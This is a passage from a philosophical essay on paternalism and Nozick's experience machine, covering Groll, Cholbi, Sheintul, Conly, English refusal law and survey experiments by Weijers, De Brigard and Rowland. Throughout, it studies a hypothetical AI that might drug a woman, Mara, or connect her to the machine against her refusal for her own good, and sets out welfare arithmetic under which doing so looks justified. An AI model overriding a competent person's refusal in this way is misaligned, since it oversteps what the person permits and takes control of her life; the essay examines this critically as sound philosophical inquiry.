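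Forrester acknowledges that his solution gives up the idea that a person's actual wants determine what is good for her. It also leaves Mara's refusal open to debunking again. If the AI has to ask whether a wish to live in a tank is fitting, it has to ask the same about a wish for contact with reality, and a hedonist will say that such contact isn't worth wanting for its own sake.

The self-direction form handles the pill better. An AI that drugs Mara's coffee takes over the direction of her life at least as thoroughly as one that puts her in the tank. Her agreement afterwards makes no difference, because the AI caused it. If she learns what the pill does and decides to take it, this objection no longer applies, which seems right.

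### How much the refusal weighs

Suppose the machine would give Mara 100 units of well-being, before we subtract anything for overruling her, and her ordinary life would give her 60. If the self-direction she would lose is worth 20 units, connecting her leaves her with 80, and she is better off inside. If it is worth 50, she ends up with 50 and is better off outside. The table also covers cases where her ordinary life is worse or the machine is better.

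| Machine and ordinary life | Self-direction worth 20 | Self-direction worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 60 | 80 inside, 60 outside: connect her | 50 inside, 60 outside: leave her out |
| 100 and 40 | 80 inside, 40 outside: connect her | 50 inside, 40 outside: connect her |
| 120 and 60 | 100 inside, 60 outside: connect her | 70 inside, 60 outside: connect her |

Giving self-direction a higher value only raises the number of units the machine must provide to justify connecting Mara. If self-direction is worth 50, the machine must provide more than 110 units, and if it is worth 500, more than 560. The philosopher Daniel Groll contrasts weighing a person's will with simply obeying it, and on the ingredient view we only ever weigh Mara's. There may be a limit to how good a machine can make someone feel, in which case a high enough value for self-direction would protect Mara in practice, but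 her protection would depend on the limits of the technology.

An ingredient theorist could say instead that benefits count for less when someone imposes them. If they count for half, the machine's 100 units are worth 50 to Mara, and she is better off outside. But a machine that gave her 130 units would still leave her better off, because half of 130 is 65 and her life outside is worth 60. The theorist could rule out every such gain only by saying that imposed benefits count for nothing, which is hard to believe, because a man whose family tricks him into taking an antibiotic still benefits when his infection clears up.

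The arithmetic can also be inconclusive. Fumagalli notes that when people value the same thing differently depending on how a question is framed, we can often still find upper and lower limits on its value. Suppose we use the desire form to measure Mara's loss from being connected, and her attachment to the real world comes out at 50 when she thinks about leaving her present life, but at 20 when she compares the two lives as an outsider would. The machine's advantage of 40 lies between these limits, so the AI can't tell whether connecting her would be good for her.

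One version of the desire theory avoids adding units up by saying that the best life for a person is the one she most wants to lead, taken as a whole. If Mara, knowing all the facts, most wants her ordinary life, that life is better for her, and extra bliss is irrelevant unless it changes her mind. But this makes it hard to explain how anyone could knowingly choose a worse life for herself, as people who make sacrifices for others seem to do. A theorist could respond by excluding wishes that aren't about the person's own good, but may then have to exclude some of Mara's too, such as a wish to know what happens to her family whether or not knowing is good for her.

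Where the theory does add values together, the second row of the table has an uncomfortable implication. Mara's refusal and the value of her self-direction are unchanged from the first row, but her ordinary life is worth 40 instead of 60. If self-direction is worth 50, this drop is enough to make connecting her good for her. So if two people thought equally hard about the machine and refused it equally firmly, an AI guided only by their welfare would override the one with the worse life first.

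## Refusal as a decision that binds others

On the authority view, once Mara has refused, the AI doesn't need to know how good her ordinary life is or how much she would enjoy the machine. It may not connect anyone who refuses, whether their life is good or bad. Philosophers have developed this view mostly by considering competent hospital patients who refuse treatment that would plainly do them good.

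### Bob and Carl

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes Bob, who has had a stroke and won't get enough nutrition to survive unless a surgeon gives him a feeding tube. The risks are minimal and Bob understands them, but he refuses because he doesn't think the operation is worth it. Groll assumes everyone agrees that Bob's doctor may try to change his mind but must not operate if she can't, even though she thinks the operation would be good for him.

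Carl needs the same operation and also refuses it. But he is somewhat confused about where he is and why, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and doesn't properly grasp the risks and benefits. He has never been competent, so he has left no earlier instructions, and a surrogate has to decide for him. The surrogate might decide against the tube because Carl so clearly doesn't want it. She may think that forcing an operation on him would do more harm than good, a particular danger with treatments such as dialysis that need the patient's continuing cooperation. Groll suggests that getting his own way may also be good for Carl in itself, since someone can lack the competence to make medical decisions and still have a picture of how his life should go.

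Bob's doctor and Carl's surrogate would both say, "He needs the tube, but he doesn't want it." Groll argues that they are reasoning differently. Carl's wish is *substantially decisive*, meaning that the surrogate weighs it with everything else that bears on Carl's good and finds that it outweighs the rest. Bob's refusal is *structurally decisive*, meaning that it excludes considerations of his good from the doctor's decision. It works like an order that only Bob has the authority to give, so she doesn't weigh it against the benefits of surgery.

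A doctor can therefore wrong Bob even if she does what he wants, and does it because he wants it. If she tells him that she has considered his wishes along with everything else and decided against surgery, he could fairly answer that it wasn't her decision to make.

Bob can object to more than the first doctor's manner. If surgeons developed a better operation a month later, the same weighing could lead her to operate on him, even though he refused as firmly as before. A doctor who treats his refusal as structurally decisive would tell him about the new operation and leave him alone if he still said no. On the ingredient view, the AI deals with Mara as the first doctor deals with Bob.

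Most philosophers define paternalism as acting against someone's will for his own good. Groll thinks this misses cases like that of Sabina, who secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. Ernest has no wish for her to act against, because it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this. Yet he would be very upset to find out, and her behaviour still looks paternalistic. Even if he had longed for her to pay, she would have fulfilled his wish only by luck, because she never considered what he wanted. Groll defines paternalism as acting for someone's good without treating his will as structurally decisive. Carl's surrogate also acts paternalistically, but her paternalism isn't wrong.

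### Claims and demands

Groll compares two kinds of authority to explain how a refusal could bind someone who knows better. Bob's doctor is an authority on feeding tubes, so when she makes a claim about them, people have a reason to believe it. But that reason is only as good as the claim is likely to be true. If you already know she is wrong about something, her saying it gives you no reason to believe it.

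You can know that complying with a demand will do no good and still have a reason to comply, perhaps a sufficient one. If your neighbour tells you not to prune the roses in her garden, you should leave them alone even if you know that pruning would help them.

On the evidence view, Mara's refusal is like a claim about her own good, so an AI that knows the claim is false can disregard it. On the authority view, her refusal is a demand that still binds the AI even if it knows she would be better off in the machine.

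The comparison shows that even if Mara's refusal is a mistake, that alone does not stop it from giving the AI a reason to leave her out, because a refusal is not a kind of claim. The comparison does not show, however, that she has the authority to demand this. A stranger who told you to leave your *own* roses alone would give you no reason to obey him.

Groll also leaves open why people have authority over their own treatment. Perhaps they have it because lives generally go better that way. Football referees have the final word for a similar reason, since matches would be worse if players could argue every decision. Yet a player must accept a particular decision even when it is wrong and makes the match worse. Groll insists only that a doctor who faces a particular refusal shouldn't ask what good will come of following it.

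### Refusal in English law

English courts treat refusals in much the same way. *Re T* (1992) concerned a pregnant woman who needed a blood transfusion after a car accident and a caesarean. She had refused blood after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Donaldson stated the general principle that an adult with mental capacity may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent".

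Under section 1(4) of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which Parliament passed later, nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise. Without such a rule, a doctor could argue that anyone who refuses a life-saving operation must be incompetent, and so treat patients like Bob as if they were like Carl. To show that Bob lacks capacity, she must show that an impairment of his mind or brain leaves him unable to understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it or communicate a decision. If he lacks capacity, she must act in his best interests and consider his wishes in working out what those are. The distinction between patients with and without capacity is close to the one between a structurally decisive will and one that is at most substantially decisive.

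T herself lost. The court allowed the transfusion because her mother's influence had undermined her decision, and because her refusal hadn't covered the emergency that followed. Lord Donaldson also held that a graver decision requires greater capacity, and that any doubt about a refusal should be resolved in favour of preserving life. So the patient's welfare does matter while a doctor is finding out whether she has competently refused, and stops mattering once it is clear that she has. This seems a sensible division, but it gives a doctor who dislikes a refusal an incentive to raise the standard of competence until the patient fails. (Whether status quo bias could make a refusal like Mara's less than voluntary is a further question.)

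The right to refuse an operation doesn't include a right to demand one, so Bob can't make a surgeon operate if other patients need her more. Groll thinks Bob can demand only that she not turn him down *simply* because she thinks the operation would be bad for him. English law gives him less than this. In Leslie Burke's case (2005), which also concerned artificial feeding, the Court of Appeal held that a patient can't require a doctor to give treatment that the doctor considers contrary to the patient's clinical needs.

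The law may be right in this disagreement. A surgeon who refuses to perform a harmful operation could be trying to control the patient's life, but she could also just be unwilling to do the harm herself. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has argued that we shouldn't confuse this kind of conscientious objection with paternalism. Similarly, the AI could refuse to build Nora the machine she wants and still respect her. Mara asks for much less, since the AI can meet her demand by doing nothing.

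### Eleanor and Zella

A doctor who overrules Bob and a surrogate who decides for Carl both act paternalistically, so Groll has to explain why only the doctor does wrong. The obvious explanation, which he calls the authority account, is that Bob has the right to make the decision and Carl doesn't.

Groll tests this with an example. Eleanor owns a large company and wants to ban trans fats from its staff cafeteria, purely for her employees' good. When she surveys them, they unanimously oppose the ban, though without particularly good reasons, and she imposes it anyway. Groll expects many people to object. They would object much less if she had wanted to cut the company's healthcare costs, so the employees don't seem to have a right to trans fats as such. The authority account therefore has to give them a more unusual right, not to have decisions made for them solely for their own good without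 their agreement. Groll thinks you could be fairly sure that Eleanor had done wrong without believing in that right.

Zella also owns a company, and her employees petition her to ban trans fats because they think a ban would be good for them. They convince her and she brings one in. She gives their wishes decisive weight in judging what is good for them, but she doesn't think she needs their permission. This is paternalism on Groll's definition, yet hardly anyone would complain. Her employees are as competent as Eleanor's, so either both employers do wrong or neither does, depending on whether that competence gives employees authority over decisions made for their own good.

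We could accept the first option and say that Zella's benevolent attitude is a little insulting, even though the ban is fine. Groll prefers to keep the original verdicts and explain them by what he calls the sound judgment account. On this account, paternalism towards a competent person is wrong when the paternalist acts partly because she believes the person is likely to judge badly. Eleanor believes this of her employees and Zella doesn't. Bob's doctor believes it of Bob, but Carl's surrogate doesn't think Carl is failing to use his judgment, since Carl lacks the capacity for sound judgment about this decision.

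The sound judgment account has trouble with people who knowingly choose what is worse for them. Suppose Mara agrees that she would be better off in the machine, but refuses because she wants news of the people she loves. An AI that cares only about her welfare might connect her without thinking that she has judged badly. It would not care about what she cares about. The account gives us no reason to call that wrong, although ignoring her in this way seems as bad as any other. Groll was unsure whether the account should replace the authority account or supplement it, and Mara's case suggests that it can only supplement it.

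Groll also admits that the account leaves a hard question open. If the paternalist has no good grounds for thinking that someone is judging badly, it is easy to see what is wrong with overruling him. But often she has excellent grounds. Bob may really be throwing his life away for no good reason. Why should the fact that he *could* have judged well protect him from being overruled when he hasn't? Groll says that answering this requires an account of what is valuable about autonomy, which he doesn't offer.

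Other writers doubt that the paternalist's opinion of Bob is the main problem. *Paternalistic persuasion* points out that when a doctor operates on a man against his will, the insult is arguably not the worst part. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, describes David Enoch's argument about a friend who wants to borrow money and will probably spend it on something bad for him, such as drugs. On Enoch's view, believing that he will is not wrong if it's true, but acting on that belief is wrong when how he lives is up to him. In *Paternalism and Rights* (2018), Groll more or less accepts such criticisms and returns to explaining what is wrong with paternalism in terms of people's rights.

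### Where the authority comes from

Philosophers largely agree that there is always some reason to avoid paternalism, but they agree much less about what that reason is. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Paternalism* reports that the editors of one collection on the subject found it still unclear what, if anything, is wrong with paternalism.

Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that nobody may compel a person to do something "because it will be better for him to do so". He worried that outsiders might misjudge a person's good and, according to *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, that states would abuse such a power. Neither worry applies to a trustworthy AI that knows Mara would be better off. Gerald Dworkin doubts more generally that utilitarian arguments can support a ban on paternalism as strict as Mill's. He also finds in Mill an appeal to the value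 of free choice itself, but argues that even this permits some paternalism.

We can admit that people make mistakes about their own good and still defer to them. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, mentions two possible reasons to defer: respect for their autonomy and humility about how well we can know what is good for someone else. An AI that knows Mara would be better off doesn't need such humility, so only her autonomy could protect her from it.

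According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service account of authority, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following her directives than by deciding for yourself. You should obey a mountain guide, for example, because she knows where the crevasses are. The service account could explain Bob's authority over ordinary doctors if doctors who obey refusals generally treat their patients better than doctors who trust their own judgement.

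But if the reasons that count are Mara's interests, the service account gives her no authority over an AI that knows more than she does about how she would fare, because the AI wouldn't serve those interests better by obeying her. She might even do better by obeying the AI, which would suggest that it has authority over her. Raz could reply that his account applies only to matters on which deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself, and whether to spend the rest of one's life in a tank may well not be such a matter. But then Mara is protected by the importance of deciding for herself, which the service account doesn't explain. Groll summarises a broader complaint by the philosopher Stephen Darwall, that Raz's theory seems to create authority where there is none.

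Darwall's own theory, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), starts from the demands people make on one another. If someone is standing on your foot, you could tell him that your pain is bad and that he is well placed to stop it, or you could tell him to get off because it's your foot. Darwall thinks the second reason depends on your authority to make demands of him, and that no information about good and bad outcomes could replace this authority. This fits Groll's asymmetry very well. But since Darwall thinks this authority can't be explained in terms of anything else, he has little to offer a critic who doubts that Mara has it.

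Joel Feinberg compared a person to a sovereign nation. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he argued that a competent adult should have the last word on his own life because it "belongs to him and to no one else" (quoted in Groll). A badly run country is still entitled to its independence, even if its neighbor would govern it better. So this reason for respecting a refusal, unlike Mill's worry about error or Raz's service account, isn't weakened when the AI knows best. It is usually hard to say which decisions belong to one person alone, since most of what we do affects somebody else. That is less of a problem in Mara's case, because nobody depends on her and the AI proposes to take over her whole life.

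For Shiffrin, a paternalist substitutes her own judgement or agency for another person's, on a matter that is properly his to control, because she thinks hers is better. Groll replies that this already assumes the person has a right to decide. When an ice hockey coach substitutes one player for another, he takes nothing that belonged to the first player. When a doctor substitutes her judgement for a patient's, we object only because the decision was the patient's. Respect for agency therefore can't explain by itself what is wrong with paternalism, and Shiffrin herself says that a full theory would need an account of which matters people have a right to control.

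### Which right the AI would violate

Groll later proposed that competent people have a right to be the only ones who act *solely or overridingly* for their own good. In his example, Fatima will probably lose her hearing if she keeps going to loud concerts without earplugs. Her friend Rob knows that she plans to take his car to one tonight, with or without his permission, so he hides his keys. Fatima has no right to the car, but Groll thinks Rob wrongs her because he hides the keys for her sake without caring whether she wants his help.

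If that were a right, many ordinary kindnesses would seem to violate it. Groll answers that we usually have implicit permission for gifts and surprise parties, and that they become objectionable if we don't care whether the other person wants them. Sheintul (2022) isn't convinced, and in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* gives the example of Amy, who knows that her colleague Sam likes reading and buys him a book for his birthday just to please him. Sam hasn't waived any rights, and he and Amy aren't close enough for us to assume that he has, but she plainly doesn't owe him an apology.

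In another version of the story, Sam has told Amy that he dislikes reading and doesn't want a book. She gives him one anyway, hoping he'll learn to enjoy it. This time she wrongs him, and Sheintul thinks this is because she ignores a decision that was his to make. Sheintul argues that if paternalism always infringes a right, it is a right against other people taking over decisions that are one's own to make. These plausibly include decisions about one's body, health, relationships and idea of a good life. She doesn't claim that anyone has this right.

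Connecting Mara for her own good would infringe both the right that Groll describes and the one that Sheintul describes. If the AI instead connected her to get her flat, it wouldn't be acting for her good, so it wouldn't infringe Groll's right. It would still violate her right over her own body, and it would still infringe Sheintul's right, because it would be taking over a decision that belonged to her. Sheintul's right is therefore closer to the authority view, on which Mara's refusal limits what others may do to her whatever their motives.

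### Respect for people who choose badly

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, takes up the question Groll left open of why people should keep the right to decide even when they decide badly. He argues that respecting someone as a rational agent means treating her as separate from oneself and not crossing her boundaries merely because one could manage things better. If we respected people's capacity to reason only when it worked perfectly, we would never respect anyone's, because everyone's can go wrong.

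Cholbi borrows the idea of opacity respect from the philosopher Ian Carter. Once a person has passed a minimum threshold of competence, we should not treat her differently because of how well she reasons. We may not be able to help noticing that she reasons badly, but Cholbi thinks we should set this aside, as a judge has to set aside hearsay. If a person is below the threshold, we may try to protect or restore her reasoning in ways that would otherwise be objectionable.

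A critic could object that respecting an ability doesn't normally mean going along with its failures. I can respect a violinist without applauding her wrong notes. But the doctor can respect Bob's ability to decide and still tell him that his decision is foolish, as long as she doesn't overrule him. I find this reply fairly persuasive as an explanation of what respect involves, though it won't move someone who thinks a person's welfare should always come first.

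### Whether a large enough benefit can override a refusal

Groll, Cholbi and Sheintul all treat paternalism towards competent adults as wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that an action's paternalism always counts against it, but other considerations may outweigh this. Their position is weaker than the authority view, which allows no such exception.

Cholbi thinks the benefit needed to justify paternalism depends on which part of a person's reasoning it interferes with. Suppose a woman wants to stop a friend from drinking. She could keep him from ever learning that alcohol exists, so that he never considers it. She could exaggerate its dangers, so that he weighs it wrongly. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could hide an invitation to a bar to help him keep to his decision. Other things being equal, the first is the worst and the last is the least bad, because hiding the invitation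 leaves him to choose his own goals. The machine would interfere with Mara in all three ways. It would frustrate her decision to stay out, give her false information about everything she cared about, and leave her unable to consider leaving. On this account, connecting her might be justified, but only if the benefit were enormous.

The idea that one reason can exclude others comes from Raz. In his example, Ann, a banker, has to decide on an investment after an exhausting day. Her tiredness has no bearing on whether the investment is good, but it is a reason not to act on her own judgement about it. An excluding reason defeats other reasons without outweighing them, so it doesn't matter how strong they are. Van Oosterum argues that anyone who wants refusals to work this way faces a dilemma. If Bob's refusal excludes all considerations of his good, paternalism towards a competent adult is never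 permissible. If a large enough benefit can defeat the refusal, then the refusal is just another reason to be weighed against the rest.

The difficult case for an absolute view is Tom, a character Van Oosterum adapts from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Tom is competent, but he wants to end his life over a passing disappointment, such as someone else adopting the rabbit he had hoped to take home. He knows he will probably change his mind. Most people would think it right to stop him for his own good.

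Defenders of exclusion could say that refusals exclude only benefits below some threshold. Van Oosterum finds any particular threshold arbitrary. That seems a little harsh, since we accept many moral limits without knowing exactly where they lie. A more serious problem is that a threshold makes Mara's protection depend on how good the machine is, which the authority view was supposed to avoid.

Van Oosterum would rather weigh reasons of welfare against reasons of autonomy, where the strength of each depends on the details of the case. Tom and a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood both have their lives at stake, but Tom's choice means little to him by his own standards, while the Witness's refusal expresses his faith. Mara is more like the Witness, at least if living in the real world is among the things she cares about most.

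This differs from the ingredient view because the reason to respect Mara's decision is not part of her well-being. Suppose connecting her would leave her seven units better off overall. An ingredient theorist would connect her. Someone who gives her autonomy a separate weight of 50 units would leave her out, but would connect her for a gain of 70. On the authority view, no gain is large enough to justify connecting her. Anyone who holds that view must either let Tom go ahead or find a principled difference between him and Mara.

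### Conly's case for coercion

Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), thinks philosophers have overrated autonomy. People eat too much, borrow too much and save too little, and years of telling them to try harder haven't solved the problem. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes her conclusion from research on decision-making that we are "intractably irrational" and can't correct this by care and introspection. She argues that if we reliably frustrate our own goals, the state should sometimes force us to act in ways that achieve them. Her proposals include a ban on cigarettes and go well beyond nudges, which steer people but leave them free to choose.

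Conly thinks the right response to human error depends on the costs and benefits of intervening, rather than on abstractions about the value of choice, according to a review by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quoted in First Things' *Justifying Paternalism*. She also rejects the charge that coercion shows a lack of respect for autonomy. Her view is appealing because, if people reason badly, deferring to them can look like politely pretending that they don't.

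Cholbi replies that we can respect an imperfect ability without pretending it's perfect, so evidence of widespread error doesn't show that respect is misplaced. This fairly answers the charge of pretence, but it doesn't settle how far respect should lead us to let people harm themselves, and Conly may still be right about cigarettes.

Mara's case is different because Conly would coerce people only to help them achieve their own goals. A smoker who wants a long life is undermining her own goal. Mara wants to live in the real world, and she achieves that by refusing. The AI could use Conly's argument against her only if it had evidence that she was refusing because of an error in reasoning, or if it insisted that she really wanted to feel happy and had mistaken living in the real world for the best way to do so.

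*Coercive paternalism and back-door perfectionism* (2014) warns against a very similar move. Perfectionists hold that the state should promote good lives whether or not people want to lead them. Conly denies that she would impose alien values on anyone, but the article argues that her position veers towards doing so. The article allows that coercion might be warranted when someone endangers her health only through a cognitive error. But some smokers understand the risk and think the pleasure is worth it. If we assume that everyone really wants health most, we have to call their choice a mistake even though they made it knowingly.

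The two cases also differ greatly in scale. A ban on cigarettes takes away one option and leaves the smoker to run the rest of her life. She knows about the ban, and can complain about it, vote against it or move abroad. Once the AI had connected Mara, she could do none of these things.

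## How reliable the refusals are: the experiments

For more than thirty years, philosophers mostly assumed that people would refuse the machine. Since about 2010, researchers have put the offer to students, philosophers and online workers, varying the story to see which details the refusals depend on. Their results matter most on the evidence view, because there a refusal's weight as evidence depends entirely on what produced it.

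### The reasons people gave

In August 2012, the philosopher Dan Weijers surveyed four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven versions of the thought experiment. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he reports that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 version preferred reality, the source of the 84 percent figure. Philosophy and marketing students did not differ significantly in their answers.

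Weijers also asked participants for their reasons, and many had little to do with the value of reality. Thirty-four percent of refusers rejected part of the story, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *imaginative resistance*. Ten percent showed *overactive imagination* by adding something the story doesn't contain. Weijers put people who found the machine "scary or unnatural" in this group. The Encyclopedia calls that unfair, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

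Even if we exclude the refusals affected by these failures, most of the remaining students refuse. If we throw out every refusal in either group and assume that the groups don't overlap, about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances remain, a refusal rate of 74 percent. If we also throw out the 9 percent who found it depressing to come out every two years, the rate is about 70 percent. But this filtering works only if people know why they refused, and Weijers concedes that some may have made up a reason afterwards for a choice they can't really explain.

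In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), he describes how that could happen. We form an intuition by rapidly and unconsciously comparing a new situation with past experiences. A thought experiment contains few details, so we unconsciously add others from real life. Every machine Mara has used has broken down at some point, so she may still be uneasy after being told that this one can't, and she may not know that this is the reason.

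The Encyclopedia reports that in Löhr's (2018) study, imaginative failures affected 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 percent of the laypeople who did, even though philosophers have more practice at following the rules of a thought experiment. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the machine. They may also be biased, because they learned from textbooks that one is supposed to refuse.

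The Encyclopedia finds imaginative resistance in published articles too. Bramble doubts that the machine could supply the pleasures of love and friendship, because artificial intelligence is too primitive to imitate people's speech and gestures. That was true enough in 2016, but Nozick had stipulated a machine that could do it. The Encyclopedia makes the same complaint about the philosopher Christopher Belshaw, who argues that the machine would have to change its user drastically. Most of us know that we are nothing special, so we would find it odd to be rivalling Proust unless the machine had altered our sense of who we are, and then it might not be us who enjoyed the success. This seems to me a better objection than the Encyclopedia allows, because readers can't simply agree to imagine that two things go together if they have reason to think they don't.

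### Starting inside the machine

Status quo bias has received more attention than any other explanation of the refusals. Weijers describes an experiment in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, for filling out a survey. They could then swap, but only about 10 percent did, although the random choice should have given many of them the item they liked less. In a study of electricity customers, one group had reliable, expensive power and the other had cheaper power that failed more often. Researchers showed both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of each group preferred the combination marked as their own, and only 6 percent wanted what the other group had.

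Psychologists often explain such results by saying that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose Mara's ordinary life is worth 60 units to her and the machine would be worth 100. If she weighs the loss of her ordinary life at 120, she will refuse the machine even if she cares only about pleasure.

In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a way of detecting the bias. Suppose a school board thinks it would be bad to lengthen the school year by a week. If the board thinks it would also be bad to shorten the year by a week, it should explain why the present length is best. If it can't, we should suspect that it likes the present length merely because it is the present one.

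EA Forum's *Reversal test* distinguishes the original test from a related check, in which we describe the proposed change as though it were already the status quo. Experimenters have mostly used this second check on the machine. The original test would be awkward to apply because it's hard to see how one could offer Mara *more* contact with reality than she has, except perhaps by telling her which of her friends have been lying to her. The philosopher Adam Kolber treated the machine as the status quo in 1994, when he asked readers whether they would get off an experience machine they were already connected to.

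Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in North Carolina, put a version of Kolber's question to undergraduates. A man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want him to unplug you. De Brigard varied what the students were told about their real lives. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 percent wanted to return to reality when told nothing about it, 13 percent when told they were really in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and 50 percent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In a further version, De Brigard added that life outside was not at all like the life they had known. Judging by the figures in Weijers's notes, 41 percent then chose reality.

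The 13 percent has become the best-known of these figures. The Encyclopedia cites it as the share who chose reality when they imagined already being in the machine, but does not mention that their real life was in prison. Comparing it with the 84 percent who chose reality in Weijers's test of Nozick's offer makes the effect of switching the starting point look enormous. Someone who values reality highly might still prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison cell, so the fairer comparison is with the 54 percent who chose to go back without knowing what their real life was like.

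A drop from 84 to 54 percent is large, but the two figures come from different students at different universities. De Brigard had only 24 students for each version, so 54 percent means 13 people, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 35 to 72 percent. It is also striking that so many chose reality, because they were giving up everything they had ever known for a life they knew nothing about, and status quo bias should have kept them where they were.

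The Monaco case is more interesting for De Brigard's side, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and very wealthy. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still rejects Nozick's interpretation and adds risk aversion as another possible explanation. But caution about an unfamiliar life can be reasonable. It also explains less in Mara's case than in the students', because she has all the facts about the machine and knows that it works.

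### Choosing for Boris

Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard's reversal makes status quo bias favour the machine instead of removing the bias. Weijers tried to make it favour neither side. In his version, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for good, and won't remember choosing. Respondents say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and friends.

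Only 55 percent chose the machine, which is too close to an even split to show that most people favour it. (Rowland gives the sample as 82 students, but Weijers's notes give 77, which fits the exact figure of 54.5 percent if 42 people chose the machine.) Weijers reasonably concludes that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states affect well-being.

Status quo bias may not explain all of the rise in the share choosing the machine, which was about 40 percentage points between Nozick's offer and Boris's. Weijers also tested versions in between, and he breaks down the rise in his later slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). Clearing up irrelevant features of the story, while still asking people about themselves, accounts for 16 points. Asking about a stranger accounts for another 12. Giving the stranger a life divided equally between the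 machine and reality accounts for the last 12, and only this step directly removes the status quo.

Weijers included a stranger because he thinks we judge more rationally when we are detached from the person affected. But respondents know nothing about Boris's friends or unfinished work. Calling these 12 points a correction therefore assumes that such attachments don't count, which ingredient theorists deny.

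Weijers had also run the experiment in 2011 with slightly different wording. In that version, people in the machine really made autonomous decisions, whereas in the 2012 version they only felt as though they did. Sixty percent of 124 students chose the machine for Boris in 2011 and 55 percent in 2012. Chance could explain this difference, but anyone who thinks self-direction is very important to well-being might have expected a bigger one.

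### Losing the people one knows

Basil Smith (2011) thought De Brigard's students might have been reluctant to lose their relationships. If you learn that your life has been a simulation and leave it, you leave everyone you know behind, whether you end up in prison or in Monaco. Smith ran his own version of the experiment with a more varied group of people in two countries. When he emphasised that leaving would mean starting life over, 71 percent apparently chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59 percent in De Brigard's nearest equivalent. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may have made status quo bias look stronger in De Brigard's results than it was, but thinks a significant bias would remain.

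Smith also objected that the samples were small and all students, and that people filling in a survey can't adopt the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. The Encyclopedia replies that calm, uninvolved people are probably better judges of what is valuable. That may be true, but it also means we can learn less about Mara from the surveys, because she really does face the choice. An AI can't work out how reliable her refusal is just by looking up what first-year students said about an imaginary choice.

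Weijers later took up Smith's suggestion. He surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He asked them to imagine that it is 2062 and that they are offered a permanent place in an experience machine while riding a hovertube to town. They have tried one before and know that it is vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. Each machine serves only one person, so they would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people but nobody real. Weijers asked the 140 respondents what would be best for themselves, and 42 percent said they should accept.

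A second group of 101 read the same story, except that all their friends, family and dependants had already accepted places in machines of their own, and respondents would have no further contact with them, whether inside a machine or outside. In this group, 68 percent said that they should accept. Weijers presented these figures at a workshop, so they deserve some caution, but a gap of 26 points between samples of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

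This looks like a better explanation of many refusals than attachment to the status quo. It also undermines those refusals much less, because people who refuse in order to keep their friends are responding to something the machine lacks. They may care a great deal about a few real people but little about reality as such. Even so, 32 percent of the second group chose reality in a scenario where everyone they loved had left it.

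Weijers also compared those who accepted with those who refused. In the first group of participants, people who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept, as were those interested in virtual reality. He warned that he had tested many variables and not yet corrected for this, so some of these links may be due to chance. If the link with depression is real, it could mean that unhappy people see more clearly what the machine offers, or that depression keeps them from recognizing the good things in their real lives.

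### Two lives that feel the same

Some philosophers think these experiments test the wrong comparison and would rather compare two lives that feel exactly the same, as Roger Crisp did. In one of his examples, one person writes a great novel and the other only seems to, inside an experience machine. If hedonism is true, the two lives are equally good, but most of us think the first is better. Eden Lin argues that we should use the machine to make this kind of comparison. Because the lives feel identical, only their relation to reality can explain a difference in value. Nobody has to leave a familiar life, so status quo bias is unlikely to affect our judgment, and we needn't ask what anyone would choose.

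Rowland tested something similar by rewriting the story of Boris. In the new version, half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences have happened in the machine and half in reality. His future will be equally long and happy whichever he chooses, and the machine won't malfunction. Rowland added that Boris will die if he doesn't pick one, so that neither life is the default. Of 81 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 73 said that the real life would be best for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

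The survey had no option for saying that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. According to the Encyclopedia, this severely undermines the result. Rowland had anticipated the objection. When respondents explained their answers, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most said something about reality mattering in itself. Also, people who thought the lives equally good would have chosen each about equally often, so if even half the sample had thought so, we would expect about 20 people to have chosen the machine. Rowland's reply seems to answer this particular objection.

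The Encyclopedia also raises what it calls the freebie problem. If two flats have the same rent and are identical except that one has a garden, you might as well take the one with the garden, even if you doubt you would ever use it. Similarly, someone who is 99 percent sure that hedonism is true should still choose the real life for Boris, because he would have just as much pleasure and there is a small chance that the real life is better. The choice therefore reveals very little about how much reality is worth.

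I think this is a fair objection to surveys that ask what Boris should *do*, but Lin asks which life is *better*. A convinced hedonist can choose the real life as a precaution and still judge the two lives equal. The people who told Rowland that reality matters in itself also don't seem to have been choosing it as a precaution.

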